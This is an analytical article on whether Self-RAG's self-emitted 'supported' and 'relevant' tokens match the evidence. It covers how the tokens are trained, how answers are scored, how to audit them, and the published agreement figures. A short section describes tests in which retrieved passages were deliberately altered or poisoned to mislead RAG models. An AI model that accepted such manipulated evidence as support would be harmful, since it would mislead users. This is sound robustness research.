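# Whether a retrieval-augmented model's own "supported" and "relevant" tokens match the evidence

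## What support and relevance tokens are and how a model learns to emit them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches passages from a collection such as Wikipedia and adds them to the user's request before a language model writes its answer. RAG reduces factual errors because the model no longer relies only on what it learned in training, and readers can check the answer against the passages. However, the retriever may return text on the wrong subject, and even with a good passage the model may write a sentence that goes beyond it or contradicts it.

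Some researchers have trained models to label their own work. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token, a word or word fragment, from a fixed vocabulary. Its developers can add tokens that stand for verdicts instead of words, called reflection tokens. A relevance token marks whether a retrieved passage gives useful information for the request. A support token marks how far the passage backs up the sentence the model has just written.

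The central example is *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Its models have 7 and 13 billion parameters and are built on Llama 2, the open model family Meta released that year. They are small and old by 2026 standards, so results obtained with them may not hold for newer models.

Support means entailment. A passage entails a statement if a reader could accept the statement from the passage alone. For example, a passage stating that alpacas are smaller than llamas entails that llamas are larger than alpacas, but not that llamas live longer, even if they do. Natural-language-inference (NLI) models, which have existed for years, are classifiers that predict whether one text entails another. A support token expresses much the same judgement, but the model that wrote the sentence generates the token as part of its output.

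### The tokens and their values

Self-RAG has four types of reflection token. The first controls the search, and the other three are critiques. The model that writes the answer, called the generator, emits all of them.

| Token | What it depends on | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | the request, with any text written so far | yes, no, continue | whether to search, or to go on using a passage already fetched |
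| IsRel (relevance token) | the request and a passage | relevant, irrelevant | whether the passage gives useful information for the request |
| IsSup (support token) | the request, a passage and a segment | fully supported, partially supported, no support or contradictory | whether the passage supports every statement in the segment that needs verification |
| IsUse (utility token) | the request and the answer | 5 down to 1 | how useful the answer is as a response |

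A segment is the unit that a support token covers. Asai and colleagues used one sentence, though the method allows smaller units.

The tokens have narrower definitions than the everyday words. "Fully supported" means that one passage supports everything in the sentence, so a sentence that faithfully repeats an error in the passage still gets this token. "Relevant" indicates that the passage is relevant to the request, regardless of the sentence that follows. The lowest support value is used both when the passage doesn't address the point and when it contradicts it. The utility token doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a 5 is not evidence that an answer is true.

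### From a question to a ranked answer

The notes that Asai and colleagues published with their code include a demonstration in which the 7B generator is asked how llamas differ from alpacas. It begins with "Sure!" and then emits the Retrieve token. In the standard configuration, the software divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and starts a search when the result exceeds a threshold, even if Retrieve is not the most probable token. The default threshold is 0.2, which is low enough to make searches frequent.

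The retriever returns five passages by default, and the generator processes them separately and in parallel. The demonstration uses only one passage, pasted in by hand, which says that alpacas are considerably smaller than llamas and are bred for their fibre, not for work. The generator emits "relevant", writes a sentence that copies the passage almost word for word, and then emits "fully supported" and a utility of 5. With five passages, it would repeat this sequence for each one and produce five candidate sentences, each with its own tokens.

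The generator emits the relevance token before it writes a sentence, so its judgment of the passage can affect what it writes, but it emits the support token afterwards, too late to change the sentence. In a biography of Rory Tapner printed by Asai and colleagues, the 13B model wrote that he had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010, although he stepped down in 2015 according to the passage it was given. The model correctly labelled the sentence contradictory, but the sentence stayed in the printed output. A negative support token is only a warning unless the surrounding software acts on it.

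Not every sentence gets a support token. When the generator emits "continue" instead of starting a new search, it keeps writing from the earlier passage, and in several of the printed outputs the later sentences have no support token. For example, a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov opens with a sentence labelled "fully supported", followed by two unlabelled sentences, one on his birth in Moscow and one on his presidency of a film producers' guild. The passage mentions neither fact. A user who saw the one favourable token could easily assume it covered all three sentences.

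To choose among the candidates, the software turns the tokens into numbers. At each position the model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and the score uses these probabilities, not just the token that won. For relevance it is the probability of "relevant" as a share of both values:

s(IsRel) = p(relevant) / (p(relevant) + p(irrelevant))

For support, "partially supported" earns half credit:

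s(IsSup) = (p(fully) + 0.5 × p(partially)) / (p(fully) + p(partially) + p(no support))

The body of the paper describes each score more simply, as the normalised probability of the most desirable value. The half credit appears only in the appendix, which gives the formulas in full. For utility, the software multiplies the normalised probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and adds them up. The total for a segment is then its likelihood under the model plus a weighted sum of the critique scores:

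total = p(segment) + 1.0 × s(IsRel) + 1.0 × s(IsSup) + 0.5 × s(IsUse)

The weights shown are the defaults, and a user can change them without retraining. An invented example shows how the parts trade off.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the segment | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| s(IsRel) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| p(fully), p(partially), p(no support) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 |
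| s(IsSup) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 × s(IsUse) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total with default weights | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Total with the support weight at 2.0 | 3.15 | 3.00 |

With the default weights candidate B wins, although its most probable support token is "partially supported" and A's is "fully supported". Doubling the weight on support reverses the result. So the sentence that reaches the user is the one with the best total, which need not be the best supported one. The half credit also hides information: a segment with 0.8 on "fully" and 0.2 on "no support" gets the same 0.8 as one with 0.6 on "fully" and 0.4 on "partially". The first carries a one-in-five chance, on the model's own figures, of having no support at all. (Whether such figures deserve to be read as chances, and what picking the top candidate does to them, is a separate matter.)

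For longer answers, the software repeats the procedure sentence by sentence. It uses beam search, keeping the two best partial answers at each step, and returns the sequence with the highest score. For stricter filtering, a developer can add a hard rule that discards any segment for which the generator emits "no support".

### How the generator learns the tokens

Having people annotate every sentence would have cost too much, so Asai and colleagues began by using OpenAI's GPT-4 as a teacher model. They sampled their training data and prompted GPT-4 separately for each type of token, with written instructions and worked examples. For support, they told GPT-4 to ignore outside knowledge and consider only whether the evidence backed the output. After discarding malformed replies, they had 11,181 support labels and 19,317 relevance labels.

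That prompt is slightly inconsistent. Its instructions reserve "fully supported" for output that is almost identical to part of the evidence, but its worked example gives that label to a looser match. The example sentence says word embeddings (numerical representations of words) are used for sentiment analysis, text classification, next-word prediction and understanding synonyms and analogies. The passage lists syntactic parsing, sentiment analysis, next-token prediction and analogy detection. Sentiment analysis is arguably a kind of text classification, but the passage doesn't mention synonyms, so a strict reader would have chosen "partially supported". The teacher model was shown this example as a correct answer, though it is hard to know how much it loosened the labels.

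The second step was to train a critic, a separate model used only to insert reflection tokens into training data. Asai and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B and trained it to predict GPT-4's label from the same material. On held-out examples, it predicted support labels well and relevance labels less well. With their own critic, they didn't have to pay for a GPT-4 call for every sentence in a large dataset or depend on a proprietary model.

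The critic then annotated the generator's training set of 145,619 examples. About 92,000 came from general instruction-following collections and the other 54,000 or so from knowledge-intensive sources such as Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. All of them already had answers. The annotation ran as follows:

1. The critic predicted whether the answer would benefit from retrieval. If not, it added only a utility token.
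2. If so, the retriever fetched passages, with the request and the whole existing answer as the query.
3. The software split the answer into sentences, and for each one the critic predicted again whether it needed a passage.
4. For a sentence that did, the critic predicted relevance and support for each retrieved passage.
5. The software inserted one passage with its tokens. It took a passage labelled relevant and at least partially supportive if there was one, and the retriever's highest-scoring one if there were several. If there was none, it picked a passage at random.
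6. The critic rated the usefulness of the complete answer.

The rule in step 5 favours passages with good labels, so favourable tokens are more frequent in the training data than they were among the passages the retriever returned. Training on this data may therefore raise the generator's prior probability of emitting "relevant" and "supported", whatever the passage. Asai and colleagues describe the data as mimicking what happens at run time, which it does in format but not in the order of events. Each training sentence existed before the retriever searched for a passage to go with it, while at run time the generator writes the sentence from the passage. A sentence that drifts from the passage it was based on may contain different, and subtler, errors than a sentence written without one.

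In the last step, the generator trained on the annotated text by ordinary next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. It was trained to maximise the probability of the answer and tokens together given the request, log p(y, r | x), whereas the critic had been trained to maximise the probability of the token given the request and the answer, log p(r | x, y). The generator therefore learned to write sentences and label them in one process, with one set of weights. The retrieved passages were in the training text but did not count towards the loss, so the generator learned to use them without learning to reproduce them. After training, the generator runs without the critic.

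A support token is a predicted label. When the generator emits "fully supported", that token was the most probable of the available continuations, given the request, the passage and the sentence. No separate program, such as an NLI model, compares the sentence with the passage. Asai and colleagues count this as an advantage over concurrent work that used an NLI model to filter passages, since Self-RAG needs no external model at run time, which makes it faster and simpler. They used an NLI model only afterwards, to score citations in the finished answers. In training, GPT-4 judged some examples, the critic learned to reproduce GPT-4's judgements, and the generator learned to reproduce the critic's, so an error at any step can pass to the next.

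### Later systems

Others adopted the recipe, sometimes changing what the tokens mean. In medicine, Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, built Self-BioRAG with the same four token types. They first tried the critic released by Asai and colleagues but found it unsuitable for biomedical text. So they had GPT-4 label 5,000 biomedical samples, trained a new Llama 2 critic on them, and used it to annotate about 122,000 instructions and filter them down to about 84,700. Their generator started from the Self-RAG weights. The original Self-RAG generator had learned its tokens from the critic they rejected, so its tokens are probably less dependable on specialist documents unless a test on such documents shows otherwise.

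*Learning to Retrieve and Reason on Knowledge Graph through Active Self-Reflection* (Zhang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) adapts the tokens to knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. Its system, ARG, keeps tokens for retrieval, relevance and utility but replaces the support token with a "rationality" token. This token marks whether a chain of links is a logically coherent route to the answer, rather than whether a passage entails a sentence. ARG also has no separately trained critic. GPT-4o-mini directly labelled the 29,117 samples used to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Relevance has three values in ARG, including a middle value of "partially", so a token with the same name can be defined differently in different systems.

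Software based on the original recipe is also available. Asai and colleagues point to a community-trained version on Mistral 7B, another open model. The documentation for LlamaIndex, a library for building RAG applications, describes a ready-made Self-RAG component that returns the answer with the highest critic score. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) still used the 7B Self-RAG model as a baseline, though its summary of the training wrongly adds a reinforcement-learning step.

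Other recent systems express the judgement in ordinary prose. The training prompt in *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) tells the model to reason inside marked sections and keep its reasoning in line with the evidence, and lets it search any number of times. After answering, the model may reflect once. This format has no fixed values for support, so there is no support token to score or take a probability from.

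A system can also produce the critique in a separate step. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) compares Self-Refine, in which a prompt makes the same model comment on its draft and revise it, with REFINER, in which a separate critic model sends structured feedback to the generator. Neither is strictly a successor to reflection tokens, since Asai and colleagues cited both in 2023 and objected that repeated rounds of feedback and revision slow the system down. Trained tokens, free-text reflection and separate critics have coexisted since then, and a handful of papers are too few to show which is now most common in deployed products. The evidence about Self-RAG's tokens applies directly only to labels that a generator learned to emit, so a user of a current RAG system first has to find out which method produced the word "supported" on the screen.

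## How to decide whether a support token is right

To check a support token, an auditor reads the passage and the segment, judges independently whether the passage supports the segment, and compares that verdict with the token. Token accuracy is the share of segments on which the two agree. It measures only whether the labels are correct, so a model whose sentences were all unsupported would score 100% if it marked every one "no support".

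Two careful auditors can report quite different error rates for the same segments because their verdicts depend on rules each must choose beforehand.

### Strict entailment or the labelling prompt

The natural standard is entailment. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines a closely related idea, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) quotes its intuitive test, in which a reader puts "According to" and the source in front of the sentence and considers whether the result is true. Asai and colleagues had much the same standard in mind. One of the works they cite for their idea of support, *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), uses the AIS guidelines for its human ratings.

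GPT-4 labelled support by a different rule. Taken literally, the "almost identical" condition for full support in its prompt would rule out most faithful paraphrases. The prompt uses "partially supported" for output containing "major information" that the evidence doesn't discuss. A sentence that copies the passage and adds one small unsupported detail fits neither description.

The worked example about word embeddings is more lenient than these instructions. Jeong and colleagues kept the rubric for their biomedical system but chose an even more lenient example. In it, a patient reports chest pain during exertion, and the output is a whole paragraph that raises angina and heart attack as possible causes and mentions an electrocardiogram or a stress test. The evidence, from a survey of how well adults in the United States recognise the symptoms of heart attack and stroke, lists the symptoms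 but doesn't mention angina, electrocardiograms or stress tests. The label is still "fully supported", and the attached explanation describes the advice to seek care as appropriate. That is a medical judgement, although the same prompt instructs GPT-4 to use no external knowledge.

The prompt also makes support depend partly on the request. Its example of partial support is an instruction about two concepts when the evidence covers only one. A sentence about the covered concept could therefore get "partially supported" even if the passage entails all of it. Evidence that is irrelevant to the instruction is a reason to choose the lowest value, "no support". Suppose a user asks for the height of K2, the retriever returns a passage on Everest, and the model gives Everest's height. The passage entails the sentence, but a labeller following the prompt could reasonably choose "no support".

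Scoring tokens against the prompt shows how well the critic and the generator reproduced GPT-4's labelling, but a reader who wants to rely on a favourable token without opening the passage needs to know how tokens score against strict entailment. Strict entailment is the harder test, and both worked examples would count as errors under it. Some of the errors an auditor finds will therefore be accurate reproductions of GPT-4's labelling.

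### Partial support, pronouns and outside knowledge

Support tokens have three values, but most measures of error need a yes or a no. The effect of the conversion is visible in data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had human judges and GPT-4o grade the same pairs of sentence and cited passage as full, partial or no support. For the 6,742 pairs that the human judges graded from scratch, their counts give these shares:

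| What counts as supported | Human judges | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support only | 41% | 46% | 5 points |
| Full or partial support | 65% | 82% | 17 points |

Both rows use the same judgements. GPT-4o appears to overstate support slightly under one conversion and greatly under the other, because it labelled many pairs "partial" when the human judges found no support.

For Self-RAG's tokens, it is better to count partial support as unsupported, both in the token and in the auditor's verdict. A reader will take "fully supported" to cover the whole sentence, as its definition does, so the token is a false endorsement if the passage backs only part of the sentence. The drawback is that a sentence with one unsupported detail counts the same as a sentence with no support, so the auditor should keep the three-level verdicts and report how many of the false endorsements involved partial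 support. Thakur and colleagues instead weight the levels 1, 0.5 and 0, much as Self-RAG does when it ranks candidates. Half credit is useful for comparing systems, but the average score doesn't show how often a label misleads.

Pronouns also need a rule, because no one can judge whether a passage supports "He was born in Moscow" without deciding who "he" is. AIS handles this by requiring that the text be interpretable. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), for example, raters first said whether they could interpret the answer and only then whether the passage supported it. An answer counted as attributable if at least two raters agreed that the passage supported it. Asai and colleagues gave GPT-4 any preceding sentences so that it could work out what a pronoun referred to.

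Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the sentence and the passage. One sentence said that "this relationship" inspired Taylor Swift's song "Dear John", and GPT-4o marked it as fully supported by a passage about her romance with John Mayer. The label is correct, because the previous sentence was about Mayer. But GPT-4o hadn't seen that previous sentence, and would presumably have given the same label if the relationship had been with someone else. An auditor can avoid this problem by replacing "this relationship" with a phrase that names Mayer before judging the sentence.

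Outside knowledge is harder to exclude than the prompts suggest. To accept "British businessman" when the passage says "UK businessman", a reader must know something the passage doesn't state. A workable rule is to allow knowledge of what words mean and simple arithmetic, but to bar facts about the particular people, places and events in the sentence. If a model adds a person's birthplace that isn't in the passage, the sentence lacks full support, even if the auditor knows the birthplace is right.

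Finally, the auditor should judge the token against the full passage the generator was given when it emitted the token. A different passage may show that the sentence is true, but it doesn't make the token correct.

### Self-RAG's printed examples

Asai and colleagues print a few outputs with their passages. Some include verdicts from the human annotators in a study of 50 samples, and others have only the researchers' comments. These examples help show how the rules work, but they are too few, and too obviously chosen for illustration, to give an error rate.

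The clearest error came on a question about who wrote *The Lie*. The retriever returned a passage about *Lying*, a 2011 essay by Sam Harris. The generator emitted "relevant", answered that Harris wrote *The Lie*, and then emitted "fully supported" and a utility of 5. The annotators marked the relevance and support tokens as incorrect. A quick check could easily miss the mistake, since everything in the sentence except the title matches the passage. Both tokens were probably wrong because the generator confused the two similar titles, so their agreement was not extra evidence that either was right.

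In the biography of Sergei Bodrov, only the opening sentence has a support token. The annotators judged the tokens correct but the answer only partially supported. Both judgments are fair, because the passage confirms the whole opening sentence, and the unsupported claims about Moscow and the film producers' guild have no token to judge.

The footballer Ronaldinho's biography has the same pattern of tokens, with "fully supported" on the opening sentence and nothing on the next two. But in his case the passage contains everything in those two sentences, including his playing position and his awards. A missing token is therefore not evidence for or against support. The two biographies have six sentences and two support tokens. Both tokens are right, so token accuracy is 100%, but four sentences have no label and the passages support only two of them. An audit should report the share of sentences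 that carry a token alongside the accuracy, and should judge the unlabelled sentences separately. Thakur and colleagues faced a similar problem and counted every sentence without a citation as "no support". That penalty is sensible for a system that ought to cite its sources, but here it would count Ronaldinho's awards, which the passage supports, as unsupported along with Bodrov's guild presidency, which it doesn't.

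Even the correct "contradictory" label in the biography of Rory Tapner depends on the rubric. The sentence overlooks his departure from Coutts, but it correctly says that he is a British businessman who became chief executive in 2010. A judge following the TREC instructions, which have no category for contradiction, could call this partial support. If partial support counts as unsupported, the token is right under either rubric.

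Asai and colleagues pay less attention to the next sentence in the same biography, which gives Tapner's date of birth, adds that he was born in London, and is labelled "fully supported". The printed passage has the date but not the city. A similar sentence in a biography of the singer G. Venugopal, also labelled "fully supported", says he was born in India, but the passage only calls him an Indian singer. With Bodrov's Moscow, that makes three biographies in which the model added a birthplace that the printed passage doesn't state. Two received the best label and the third received none. A judge can easily accept such an addition because the rest of the sentence is nearly a copy of the passage and the rubric has no clear place for a minor unsupported detail. The tokens can still catch additions. Another sentence says Venugopal sang over 300 songs for Malayalam, Tamil and Hindi films, while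 the passage says more than 300 films and mentions only Malayalam, and the generator correctly labelled that sentence "partially supported".

The last example is more debatable. Asked when Sunday became the seventh day of the week, the 13B model wrote that Constantine's adoption of Sunday as a day of rest in AD 321 made it the seventh day, and emitted "fully supported". The printed passage says that Constantine adopted Sunday as a day of rest, and that the seven-day week and an older Roman cycle continued side by side until at least 354. A strict reader would choose "partially supported", because the passage doesn't give Sunday's position in the week or say that the decree changed it. Asai and colleagues defend only the part about the day of rest in their comment.

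However, Asai and colleagues abridged both this passage and the Tapner passage, and the missing lines might contain the claim about the seventh day or Tapner's birth in London. Anyone auditing a live system should store the complete passages with the answers.

### A correct token on a false passage

All of these verdicts concern the passage, which may be wrong. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, give the example of a retrieved text repeating the myth that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model that follows this text and answers "yes" is mistaken, but "Fully supported" would still be the correct token because the text supports the answer.

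Chen and colleagues measured how much such passages reduce accuracy. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash alter the evidence for 2,250 questions and claims by swapping names, shifting dates, introducing contradictions or adding distracting material. They then tested several ways of answering from the altered evidence. Ordinary RAG on the same Gemini model answered 63.0% correctly. A prompt that imitates Self-RAG's reflection tokens raised this to 67.0%, and an instruction to override the context where it conflicts with established facts raised it to 73.5%. The reflection prompt helped with swapped names and contradictions, but not with shifted dates or distractors.

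The ordering makes sense because the instruction that helped more told the model to use outside knowledge, which a support judge must ignore. These figures are for final answers from a prompted model and don't measure the accuracy of Self-RAG's trained tokens, but they suggest that support labels offer only limited protection when the source is false.

*FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) raises the same objection to consistency checks in general, arguing that an answer can pass because it agrees with poisoned evidence. Its pipeline searches for passages that would refute the draft answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, the pipeline scored about 80%, compared with 71% to 72% for GPT-4o prompted to follow Self-RAG's steps. The size of this gap is less certain than the objection, which doesn't depend on these results, because GPT-4o also graded the answers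 and the study is one researcher's preprint.

An answer can also be right without being supported. *SelfGraphRAG* (2026) reports an example from PubMedQA, a biomedical test with the options yes, no and maybe. The system correctly answered "yes" but justified it with conditions that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. An auditor who scored support tokens by whether the final answer was correct would accept "fully supported" here. To avoid this, the auditor can record separately whether the passage supports each segment and whether the segment is true, and compare the token only with the verdict on support.

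### Counting the errors

Suppose an auditor draws 200 segments at random and judges each by strict entailment, with partial support counted as unsupported. The figures are invented.

| | Passage supports the segment | Passage does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token: supported | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Token: unsupported | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The 30 segments in the top row are the false endorsements. The usual measures are:

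- Accuracy, the share of all tokens that are right: (150 + 12) / 200 = 81%.
- Precision of "supported", the share of "supported" tokens that are right: 150 / 180 = 83%.
- Unsupported segments caught, the share of unsupported segments that the token flags: 12 / 42 = 29%.
- Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond what chance would produce: about 0.29.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here the tokens are favourable 90% of the time and the auditor's verdicts 79% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21 = 73% of segments. The calculation is then:

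kappa = (0.81 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732) ≈ 0.29

The tokens' accuracy of 81% is only two percentage points higher than that of a program that labels every segment "supported" without reading it. Such a program would score 79% on this sample because 158 of the 200 segments are supported. The tokens also miss 30 of the 42 unsupported segments, which are the ones a reader would most want to know about. Accuracy becomes even less informative as generators improve, because if 95% of a model's sentences were supported, the same program would score 95%.

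*SelfGraphRAG* describes the same effect on PubMedQA, where most of the correct answers are "yes". Overall accuracy made a standard RAG system look better than it was, because the system got almost none of the questions right when the answer was "no" or "maybe".

The right measure depends on how people use the token. Someone who accepts "fully supported" without checking should look at the precision, which shows how often a favourable token can be trusted. In the invented audit, one in six is wrong. If only flagged sentences go to a human reviewer, the share of unsupported segments caught matters more. At 29%, most of the unsupported sentences would never reach the reviewer.

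A random sample also leaves few unfavourable tokens to judge. The audit has only 20, and the observed rate of 12 out of 20 has a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. The interval for the 180 favourable tokens is narrower, about 77% to 88%. It's therefore better to sample by token value, for example 100 segments for each of "fully supported", "partially supported" and "no support", plus a group of sentences with no token.

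The auditor then needs to weight the results to match the mix of tokens that users see. If an auditor checks 100 "supported" and 100 "unsupported" tokens, with the same error rates as before, about 17 segments in the first group and 60 in the second will be unsupported. The auditor might conclude that 78% of unsupported segments (60 of 77) are labelled correctly. In real use, however, "supported" tokens are nine times as common as "unsupported" ones. Weighting the two groups by 0.9 and 0.1 returns that figure to 29%, and returns the accuracy to 81% from about 72% in the raw sample.

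All these measures treat the auditor's verdict as correct, but human verdicts on support are not very stable. In the TREC data, human judges working from scratch chose the same one of three levels as GPT-4o for 56% of the pairs. Chance would produce about 34% agreement, given how often each side used each level, so kappa is roughly 0.33. Thakur and colleagues had an independent person reassess 537 sampled pairs. That person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original human judge (0.07). One of the printed disagreements suggests why. The sentence is about Swift's relationships with Jake Gyllenhaal and Joe Jonas, but the passage, as printed, covers only Gyllenhaal. The human judge chose full support, while GPT-4o chose partial support, which fits that excerpt better.

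The human judges also matched GPT-4o more often, 72% of the time, when they could see its label before choosing their own. These judgments covered a different set of topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole increase. Still, annotators who can see the model's token will tend to agree with it, so the auditor should hide the tokens until the verdicts are in. At least two people should judge each segment.

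## How far the tokens agree with human annotators and with the teacher model

In 2023, Asai and colleagues checked Self-RAG's labels at three stages. They reviewed a sample of GPT-4's labels themselves, counted how often the critic reproduced GPT-4's labels, and asked human annotators whether they agreed with the tokens in the generator's finished answers.

| Comparison | Support | Relevance | Usefulness |
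|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the researchers, 20 labels of each type | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| Critic with GPT-4, held-out labels | 93.5% | 80.2% | 73.5% |
| Generator with annotators, PopQA | 90% | 95% | no figure |
| Generator with annotators, biographies | 85% | 90% | no figure |

PopQA is a set of short factual questions. The researchers used 1,399 of them, all about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

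Most of the agreement figures for support are around 90%, but the judges and texts differ from one comparison to the next, and the human checks are very small. None of the comparisons measures how faithfully the generator reproduces the labels of the critic it learned from.

### GPT-4 and the researchers

For each token type, the researchers drew 20 examples at random and judged them with the same instructions and worked examples that GPT-4 had received. They agreed with GPT-4 on 18 of the 20 support labels, 19 of the 20 relevance labels and 16 of the 20 usefulness labels. Most of the disagreements on usefulness were between neighbouring ratings, such as 4 and 5.

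Twenty examples are too few to establish an error rate. For agreement on 18 out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 70% to 97%. The researchers might therefore have disagreed with as few as 300 or as many as 3,400 of GPT-4's 11,181 support labels. Measuring a rate near 90% to within five percentage points would have required about 140 examples.

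The 90% also measures agreement under the labelling prompt, not under strict entailment. A researcher who followed the prompt's lenient example on word embeddings would have approved similar mistakes in GPT-4's labels. The researchers were checking their own prompt, so they probably read its vaguer terms, such as "major information", as they had intended. Outside annotators who applied strict entailment might well have agreed with GPT-4 less often.

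The researchers ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, which added some noise to its labels. At that setting, GPT-4 samples each label according to its probabilities instead of always returning the most likely one, so two runs could label a borderline example differently. The critic learned from a single draw per example, and even a perfect critic couldn't have predicted which label GPT-4 would draw in borderline cases.

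### The critic and GPT-4

To test the critic, Asai and colleagues held back some of GPT-4's labels and counted how often the critic chose the same one. In the body of their paper, they claim over 90% agreement on most token types, but the appendix shows only two of the four types above 90%, Retrieve (93.8%) and support (93.5%). In the appendix, they claim over 80% in most aspects, which is true of three types, though only barely for relevance (80.2%).

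The low figure for relevance is surprising, because relevance looks like the easier label to learn. It has two values, while support has three, and the critic had more relevance labels to learn from. Model size doesn't explain the low figure either. Another critic, trained on FLAN-3B, has less than half as many parameters as the Llama 2 critic but scored slightly higher on relevance, at 82.0%. It scored only 73.1% on support.

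One possible explanation is that GPT-4's relevance labels were inconsistent. Whether a passage gives "useful information" for an open-ended request is often a matter of degree, and no critic can reliably predict a label that varies from run to run. The researchers agreed with GPT-4 on relevance 95% of the time, which seems to count against this, but they compared only 20 examples, so the true rate could be as low as 76%.

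These percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4 used each label, and the published table gives only one overall accuracy for each token type. Suppose GPT-4 and the critic each called three quarters of the passages relevant. Two unrelated sets of labels in those proportions would agree on 62.5% of passages, so 80.2% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.47. If both had instead called half the passages relevant, kappa would be about 0.60. The 93.5% accuracy for support is hard to interpret for the same reason.

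Overall accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the errors. The critic differed from GPT-4 on 6.5% of the support labels. This would do little harm if the critic mostly rated supported sentences too low, but if it mostly rated unsupported sentences too high, the generator would have learned from those labels to mark unsupported sentences as supported.

### The same critic on biomedical text

When they built Self-BioRAG, Jeong and colleagues tested the critic on unfamiliar biomedical material. They set aside some of their 5,000 GPT-4-labelled examples and measured how well the critic agreed with GPT-4. The first column below repeats the critic's results on its own test set.

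| Token type | Self-RAG critic, original test | Self-RAG critic, biomedical test | Retrained critic, 7B | Retrained critic, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 93.5% | 69.9% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Relevance | 80.2% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| Retrieve | 93.8% | 65.8% | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Usefulness | 73.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% | 91.2% |

Agreement on support fell by almost 24 points. The prompt could explain some of the fall, because Jeong and colleagues gave GPT-4 different worked examples and the original critic had learned from the old ones. But retraining the critic on labels made with the new prompt recovered only six points for the 7B version and just over seven for the 13B version, so most of the gap has another cause. The researchers described the results for retrieval and support as far lower than they had expected.

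Biomedical support may be harder to judge, for GPT-4 as well as for the critic, or 5,000 examples may have been too few. The paper describes the new critic's starting point both as Llama 2 and as Self-RAG's own critic. If it started from Self-RAG's critic, a shortage of examples is a weaker explanation, because that critic had already learned from 11,181 general support labels.

The original critic did better at judging relevance on the biomedical examples than on its own test set. The biomedical set probably had more easy cases or a more lopsided mix of labels, since a critic trained on general text is unlikely to be better at medical passages. This is another reason not to compare raw percentages across test sets.

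Self-BioRAG's filtering step gives little protection against wrong labels. It discarded training examples in which the critic had produced an invalid token, such as "Continue Generation", but a mistaken "fully supported" would pass the filter because it is a valid token.

The 93.5% figure is therefore not a reliable guide for specialist documents. Even the retrained 7B critic disagreed with GPT-4 on about one support label in four, and that rate doesn't account for GPT-4's own mistakes.

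### Combining the two error rates

Asai and colleagues didn't compare the critic directly with human judges, but their first two comparisons imply that it would agree with people on between 83.5% and 96.5% of support labels. GPT-4 differed from the researchers on 10% of these labels, and the critic differed from GPT-4 on 6.5%. Agreement is lowest if these differences fall on separate examples (100 − 10 − 6.5 = 83.5%). It is highest if the critic departs from GPT-4 only where GPT-4 differed from the researchers, and picks the researchers' label each time (100 − 10 + 6.5 = 96.5%).

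The same reasoning for relevance starts from error rates of 5% and 19.8%.

| Agreement between critic and people | Support | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 83.5% | 75.2% |
| Errors unrelated to each other | about 84% | about 77% |
| Best case | 96.5% | 85.2% |

The lower figures are more realistic because imitation training tends to produce something close to the worst case, in which the critic repeats all of GPT-4's mistakes and adds some of its own. To reach the best case, the critic would have to correct GPT-4's mistakes without having been trained on any corrected labels.

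The table uses the rates measured in the 20-example check. At the lower end of that check's interval, the worst case drops to about 63% for support and 57% for relevance. The calculation also assumes that both error rates apply to the text the critic later labeled. This is reasonable for Self-RAG, because the researchers sampled GPT-4's examples from the same training data, but there is no such assurance for Self-BioRAG. If GPT-4 were also right on 90% of biomedical support labels, the worst case for the retrained 7B critic would be about 66%.

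A system can avoid the second set of errors by omitting the critic, as the knowledge-graph system ARG does, but then the teacher model has to label every training example.

### Human annotators and the generator

The check closest to a user's experience compares human judgements with the generator's tokens. Asai and colleagues report drawing 50 samples from the PopQA and biography results. Annotators judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the passage was sufficient to verify it. Among answers for which the generator had not emitted "irrelevant" or "no support", they found 92.5% of the PopQA answers and 70% of the biographies both plausible and supported. The opening table shows how often the annotators said the relevance and support tokens matched their own inspection.

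These percentages don't fit a simple sample of 50. If the annotators had judged 25 answers from each set, each answer would be worth four percentage points, and none of the six published figures would be possible. With 50 from each set, 90% and 70% would be possible, but 95% would require 47.5 answers. Forty from each set fits all six figures. The researchers may have drawn 50 from each set and dropped ten with unfavourable tokens, or the total may have been 80. Forty PopQA answers and ten biographies would add up to 50, but 85% of ten is 8.5, so the annotators would have had to count more than one token in some biographies. Averaging over several annotators could also explain the fractional counts.

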